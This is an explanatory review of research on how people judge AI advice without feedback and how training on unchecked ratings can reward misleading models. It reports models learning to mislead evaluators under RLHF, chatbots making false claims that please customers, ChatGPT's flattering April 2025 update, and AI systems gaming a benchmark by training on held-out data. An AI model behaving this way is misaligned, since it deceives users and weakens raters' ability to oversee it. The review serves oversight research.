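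Trust in the AI was high from the start. In the first conversation, before it had any track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. After that, the main effect of feedback was to lower trust when the AI made mistakes. A user who never learns of an AI system's mistakes may therefore keep trusting it as much as on the first day.

These experiments exaggerate how easily people could learn from feedback in ordinary use, because real AI systems are rarely always right or always wrong. Five outcomes, for example, would hardly be enough for a user to distinguish a system that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time. The user would see at most one mistake in five answers 98% of the time with the first system and 84% of the time with the second.

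Other features of the design may exaggerate how badly people do without feedback. Participants had no financial reason to be accurate, and conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. The adviser was also instructed to persuade people of false answers, while AI systems in normal use make most of their mistakes without such an instruction. Everyone who received no feedback was a student at a single American university, because the adults in the fourth experiment all received it. Someone who has used the same system for a year, for work that matters to them, might notice more of its mistakes.

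### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

People who don't learn outcomes can still notice how often an adviser agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with people recruited online, who predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. After making each prediction, they saw a computer model's prediction and could change their own. The first 20 cases were ones that most people felt confident about. Depending on the group, the model agreed with the majority's view on 40%, 70% or all of them, and nobody learned which predictions were right.

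How often the model agreed with people on those confident cases significantly affected how willing they were to follow it on the next ten. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. Participants then relied mostly on that figure to decide how much to follow the model, and no longer on how often it had agreed with them.

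Using agreement this way is sensible for people who know the subject. If a person is right with probability a and the model with probability m, there are two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent, then they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) with a model that is right 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time with a model that guesses, so frequent agreement is a sign of a good model. Someone who is right half the time will agree with any model 50% of the time, so agreement carries no information about how good the model is.

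Jones and colleagues put their participants in this position. Each participant had answered two of the first four questions correctly, so the adviser that was always right and the one that was always wrong each agreed with them twice. Earlier research on human advisers had found that people can sometimes tell good advice from bad without learning outcomes, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have blocked one way of doing this. Their results without feedback are therefore a better guide to what happens when people ask about unfamiliar subjects than to how experts would judge an AI system in their own field.

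Agreement can also mislead people who do know the subject, if the model makes the same mistakes as they do. A model that copied every judgment of the person who is right 80% of the time would agree with that person in every case and never correct a mistake. To that person, it would look better than the model that is right 90% of the time, which agrees in only 74% of cases. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could make up for them.

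People also take agreement between parts of a single AI system as confirmation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from a system that combined an assessment of each car's photos with an assessment of its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

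Seeing that the two assessments agreed made people more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was right, but seeing that they disagreed didn't change what people did. Trusting agreement was understandable, since a conclusion is often more likely to be correct when two sources agree on it. But how much more likely depends on the system, and users can't learn this unless somebody compares the system's advice with actual prices.

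### Feedback that corrects only part of an error

Other experiments have found slower and less complete correction than the speed-dating experiment, which might suggest that people adopt accurate figures about an AI system as soon as they see them. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the actual scores.

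Workers who never saw the scores thought the AI had beaten them by an average of 3.0 questions per set, and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the sixteenth set, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 questions above an equally high-scoring person. Their estimates for separate topics, such as mathematics and video games, were also still too close to the AI's overall average.

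A mistaken belief about oneself can also persist despite feedback. Some of the workers assessed an AI or a person who scored about three questions lower than the average worker. Even after seeing both sets of scores many times, they predicted similar results for themselves and this weaker partner. Someone with that belief would defer to the AI too often, even with a fairly accurate idea of its ability.

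Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how seeing an AI tool make mistakes affected people's willingness to use it. They showed 577 American adults the tool attempting ten diagrams, of which it failed on one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. Under the bidding rules, participants did best by bidding what that chance was worth to them.

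| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column multiplies the reward by the success rate participants had seen. The value of a try fell by 20 cents between the first group and the last, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own ability could explain why bids were low in general, as could some participants' dislike of gambling. These reasons explain less well why people who had watched the tool fail five times as often bid only slightly less. Incomplete correction doesn't always lead to too much trust, since here it led people to underuse a good tool.

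### Checking a single answer

A person who knows that an AI system is right about three times in four still has to find the answers that are wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this task because it matters for AI oversight, where people try to check the work of systems that may know more than they do. They chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, so that few participants would already know the answers.

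In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers told them the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's direct answers would have raised it to 75%. Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

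The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. The procedure included no feedback on whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn over the 48 questions whether their way of checking worked.

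The freelancers ended up right on 73–74% of the questions, and GPT-4 on 75%. For half of them, GPT-4 had also suggested points to research, but this didn't help. Most worryingly, research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, including in the second round of the study, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. They suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims. For example, an explanation of a legal question might contain five true statements and one false one that leads to the wrong conclusion. A person who checks three of the six at random has an even chance of missing the false one, and if they miss it, the checking will make them more confident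 in the wrong answer.

The questions themselves could also have been misleading. If a case is hard enough to mislead GPT-4, the relevant web pages may also mislead a person who hasn't seen an AI answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a large group of people who looked into the same questions without seeing AI answers, and Recchia and colleagues had only ten. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but two people are far too few to show that the AI's answers did harm.

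### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also misjudge whether AI helps them with work they know well. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, has updated a trial it ran in early 2025. In that trial, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

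Programmers quickly learn whether their code works, but not how long the task would have taken without AI. They saw how long each task took only with AI or only without it, just as an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. They could have worked out AI's effect by timing many tasks done with it and many done without it, as METR did.

The slowdown estimate is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among ten developers from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new developers, they took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because it meant doing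 half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

Developers may have had some ability to predict which tasks AI would help with, which forecasters call resolution, even though they had been wrong about its overall effect. TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's newer data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI tools may since have improved enough to save time, as developers believed they did, but this wouldn't mean that developers had become better at judging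 how much time they save.

### From trusting an adviser to rating outputs

Some of these results apply to raters better than others. High initial trust in AI may matter less when a rater compares two answers from the same model. If she trusts the model too much, she will probably overrate both answers and may still choose the same one. Too much trust would do more damage if she had to score each answer separately or report that both were wrong.

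To choose well between two answers, a rater mainly needs to tell true claims from false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations, from all four experiments, in which the AI disagreed with the participant and the AI's record couldn't explain the result. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. This gap was about 17 percentage points for people who had been 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point for those who had been 50% confident. A rater who knows little about the subject may therefore find a wrong answer nearly as convincing as a right one.

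Raters have an advantage over Jones and colleagues' participants, who heard only one side. Two competing answers can expose a mistake that neither would reveal alone, as the opposing arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first study apparently did when the model was wrong. But this helps only if the answers differ on the point that matters, and two answers from the same model may well contain the same mistake.

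The large effect of feedback on trust is a poor guide to how much feedback would improve ratings. Jones and colleagues' participants had to learn only whether to believe a particular adviser, and every outcome supported the same conclusion. A rater would have to learn which features of an answer tend to go with mistakes, and these may differ between law and medicine or change when developers update the model. This is more like learning from several imperfect cues, a task in which seeing outcomes alone has often helped little.

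Rating a system can also affect how accurate people think it is. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports that participants who gave a system feedback meant to improve it thought it was less accurate than other participants did, regardless of how its accuracy changed. People who look for faults all day might therefore become too skeptical, whereas the students who took an AI's advice were too trusting. It is unsafe to assume that raters are overconfident in AI answers just because users are.

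None of these experiments observed professional raters at their usual work. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers come closest, since they were paid, worked for weeks and had time to look things up. But they judged one answer at a time, and none of them got feedback, so the study can't show what feedback would have changed. A direct test would randomly choose which raters learn how the answers they rated turned out, such as whether advice worked or a program failed a week later. All the raters would then compare new pairs of answers and state how likely each of their choices was to be right. In some pairs, the wrong answer should be better written than the right one, because a rater who has only ever seen the text has no reason to suspect the wrong answer.

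## What happens to AI systems trained on unchecked judgments

Developers train AI systems to produce more of what raters prefer, so a rater's mistakes can change the system she rates. When she rates a piece of advice, she is only predicting how useful it will be, and training rewards the model for a favorable prediction. The model can therefore gain by giving better advice or by making the same advice look better.

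### How training can exploit raters' errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Of its 20 wrong answers, 15 contain obvious mistakes and 5 look convincing. A rater approves the 80 right answers and the 5 convincing wrong ones, so 94% of the answers she approves are right. If training then makes the other 15 wrong answers convincing too, she approves all 100, and only 80% of them are right. Her approval rate has risen from 85% to 100%, but the model is no more accurate. If she is still 94% sure of each answer she approves, she is now overconfident by 14 percentage points, even though she is as good as before at spotting obvious mistakes.

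A tired rater's occasional wrong clicks favor no particular kind of answer and tend to average out over thousands of ratings. But a mistake that many raters share, such as trusting any answer with precise statistics, consistently rewards the same behavior. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that their ratings are safe to train on.

An approving rating also differs from a self-fulfilling judgment, because it doesn't make bad advice turn out well. Anyone who checked the outcome would still see the mistake.

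If a model can find the right answer and raters usually recognize it, giving that answer may be the easiest way to get a high rating. The risk that the model will instead learn to make its answers look better without making them more accurate is greatest when it can't find the right answer or raters can't recognize it.

### An early experiment and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on the preferences of users comparing chatbots.

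The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

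| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Evaluators spent at least as long on outputs produced after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. They also became certain of more wrong answers to the questions about passages. However, the payment rules discouraged them from saying 50%, so their confidence ratings weren't true probabilities.

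Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length, which they estimate made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

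When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators or the other reward model.

The programming result may be more reliable. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the effect. That version includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that shortened inputs are common in practice and that withholding the passage imitates real evaluators who don't have time to read long documents.

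The reply is somewhat persuasive, since raters often judge answers they can't check. But real developers would normally give the model the document it is answering questions about. The experiment on passages shows what can happen in an extreme case, when the model usually lacks the information to answer and the reward model can't check the answer. It doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

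### Rating advice in hindsight

Liang and colleagues studied the mechanism more directly, by comparing ratings given right after a conversation with ratings given once the rater knew the result. They distinguish two ways of valuing advice:

- Foresight value is the average usefulness a person expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
- Hindsight value is the average usefulness according to a simulator that works out the consequences separately.

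Both multiply the probability of each possible outcome by how good it would be and add up the results, but one uses the person's probabilities and the other uses the simulator's. The AI system can influence the person's beliefs through what it says, but it can't influence the simulator's probabilities in the same way as long as the simulator doesn't read the conversation.

Suppose a shopper needs a TV with 8K resolution. The store's information doesn't give the resolution of one cheap model, and there is a 30% chance that it has 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says that the resolution is unknown, the shopper buys nothing. If it falsely says that the resolution is known to be 8K, the shopper becomes 95% sure and buys the TV.

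| Chatbot's answer | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| "The resolution isn't listed" | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, it has 8K" | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |

Immediate ratings reward the false claim, and ratings in hindsight reward the honest answer.

Some advice has consequences for years, so a rater can see only part of the outcome. Liang and colleagues show that this matters less and less as the follow-up gets longer, if people care less about the distant future. When each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and the follow-up covers N periods, the estimated difference between two AI systems can be wrong by at most

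γ^(N+1) × (best reward per period − worst reward per period) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 periods but only 0.05 after 50. Follow-up could therefore need to be long, which is one reason to simulate outcomes rather than wait for them.

#### Simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, a customer had one essential requirement and a choice of three options. The chatbot could see the options' features, but the customer had to ask about them. Some features were unspecified, so the honest answer was sometimes "I don't know."

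The customers were simulated too, by a larger language model that made the decision and rated which of two chatbots had given better service. It gave immediate ratings straight after the conversations, and hindsight ratings after it was told whether the chosen option met the requirement. For each of the three tasks, the researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training.

They scored the real usefulness of each decision, giving 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that didn't meet the requirement. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,860 for an 8K TV when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

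The table shows the results for one of the shopping chatbots. Satisfaction also runs from −1 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Average satisfaction | Average real usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| In hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| In hindsight, with a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered usefulness. An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet they were almost as satisfied as the scale allowed. A company that tracked only satisfaction would have chosen this chatbot over the better one. Training on hindsight ratings raised both measures. The restaurant and course chatbots followed the same pattern.

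#### Real customers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight. Participants chose from a few set questions, decided what to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

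| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants couldn't tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is the best evidence that the problem isn't limited to simulated customers. But the purchases were imaginary and the study took about five minutes, so people had little reason to doubt the chatbot or check its claims elsewhere.

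The human participants tested the finished chatbots but didn't supply the training ratings. To check that the simulated judge was realistic, Liang and colleagues had 30 people rate each of ten scenarios, and the judge agreed with the majority in all ten. Ten cases are too few to establish that it nearly always agrees, since a judge that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still agree in all ten about 6% of the time. Majority votes also don't show how much individual raters differ.

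#### What a simulator can get wrong

Simulated outcomes are only as accurate as the simulator. In the TV example, suppose the simulator puts the chance that the cheap model has 8K at 60%, when it is really 30%. The false claim then has a hindsight value of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, higher than the honest answer's 0, so training would again favor the lie. The chatbot can't raise the simulator's 60% by being more persuasive, but it can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

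When Liang and colleagues used a weaker simulator, the chatbot's own underlying model, usefulness fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This suggests that a simulator doesn't have to be very good to help. But these tasks were easy to simulate, because the result depended mostly on whether a product had a particular feature. Someone who asks whether to leave a job needs a prediction about years of their life, and a simulator may be no better at that than a rater.

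Ratings in hindsight can also leave out part of the outcome. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended a $950 model and said it was the only suitable one, although another suitable model cost $770. The simulated customers in training had learned whether their own purchase was suitable, but not what the alternatives were like.

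### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

A similar pattern appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind it, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

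OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users could rate an answer within seconds, but the result of an impulsive decision might take weeks to appear and might never reach OpenAI.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reactions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The trial couldn't serve as an independent check on the training, because both relied on users' immediate approval.

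This is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't publish figures on what happened to users who followed the model's advice. The raters were also ordinary users rather than paid evaluators. Users may be easier to flatter because the conversation is about their own lives, but they are also more likely to eventually learn whether the advice was good.

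In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret following bad advice. It helps less when they never find out the advice was bad, or blame someone else for the result, because even later satisfaction ratings don't measure what happened.

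### Substitutes for outcomes

Developers can't wait years to learn how every answer turned out, so they use substitutes for those outcomes. A gold item (a question with a reference answer) is only as reliable as the substitute that supplied its answer.

| Substitute | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Whether a program works on the inputs tested | Failures on other inputs |
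| Computer-checked proofs | Whether a precisely stated claim follows from its assumptions | Whether it was the right claim to prove |
| Later audits of some ratings | How a sample of answers really turned out | Rare mistakes, and changes to the model since then |
| Simulated consequences | Whether advice works out well in the simulator | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Expert consensus | Whether an answer matches specialists' opinion | Mistakes that the specialists share |

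Software tests work well if there are enough of them. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, while the one written after training passed only 26.8%. But the evaluator's few tests found errors only in the earlier, better program. Developers can reduce this problem by using many tests and keeping some of them out of training.

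A computer-checked proof covers every possible input rather than a sample, but people still have to specify what the program should do. For example, if a programmer only requires a sorting program's output to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. For advice about laptops or careers, nobody can state the goal precisely enough to prove anything useful.

Later audits are the only substitute in the table that uses real consequences of the model's answers. A developer could choose 200 rated answers at random, find out months later what happened, and compare the results with the raters' stated confidence. If raters judged 80% of the answers correctly, the audit would usually measure that rate to within about six percentage points. An audit is less useful for finding rare problems, because a convincing mistake that occurs in 1% of answers has a 13% chance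 of not appearing in the sample. By the time the results arrive, the developer may also have trained a new model that makes different mistakes.

Audits are useful even when a task has an objective score. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI systems designed experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate AI system ran them. The final score came from data the system being tested couldn't see. An AI auditor then looked for scores obtained by breaking the rules, and people confirmed each case it found. A third of the invalid results came from training on data set aside for checking progress. The auditor flagged none of the final results from the newest models.

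The best system reached the human experts' scores with less than half as much computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn could show this because they scored the results of experiments rather than experts' opinions. But they chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, so the finding may not apply to research whose value takes years to become clear.

### When the reference answer is expert opinion

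AI safety research is often of that slower kind. Nobody can yet check whether a method will prevent harm from AI systems that don't exist. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tests whether AI models can predict which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It treats the researchers' judgment as the correct answer because no better standard is available.

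Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's scores with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so that partners who had persuaded each other would not inflate the measured agreement.

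The researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it, about as often as expected by chance. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion (68%, from 65 comparisons). For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept strongly confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time.

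The researchers' confidence therefore helped predict whether their colleagues would agree with them, but nobody knows whether it also helped predict which research would succeed. The 77% describes only the clearest cases, so it overstates how often they agreed in general, just as a test made of easy gold items overstates an annotator's accuracy on ordinary work. However, they had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and might agree more if they had longer.

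Recordings of the discussions help show which disagreements outcomes could settle. About 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, which careful reading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, and running the experiment could resolve many of these. But 21% came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and even complete knowledge of the results wouldn't necessarily settle those.

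Using experts' opinions as the correct answers also limits what the test can show about AI models. Suppose the preferred proposal is actually better in 70% of the pairs. A model that always identified the better proposal would then score 70%, below the researchers' 77%, and a model trained to raise its score would do best by copying the researchers' mistakes. A low score could therefore mean that a model has poor judgment or that it disagrees with the experts for good reasons, though scores near 50% are little evidence of good judgment.

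One alternative is to wait and see what researchers do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models often chose the same topics as human researchers but rarely the same specific approaches. Later papers provide information that raters couldn't have had in 2025, but they are an incomplete record of outcomes. They show which ideas researchers pursued and managed to publish, but give little evidence of whether the ideas they passed over would have worked.
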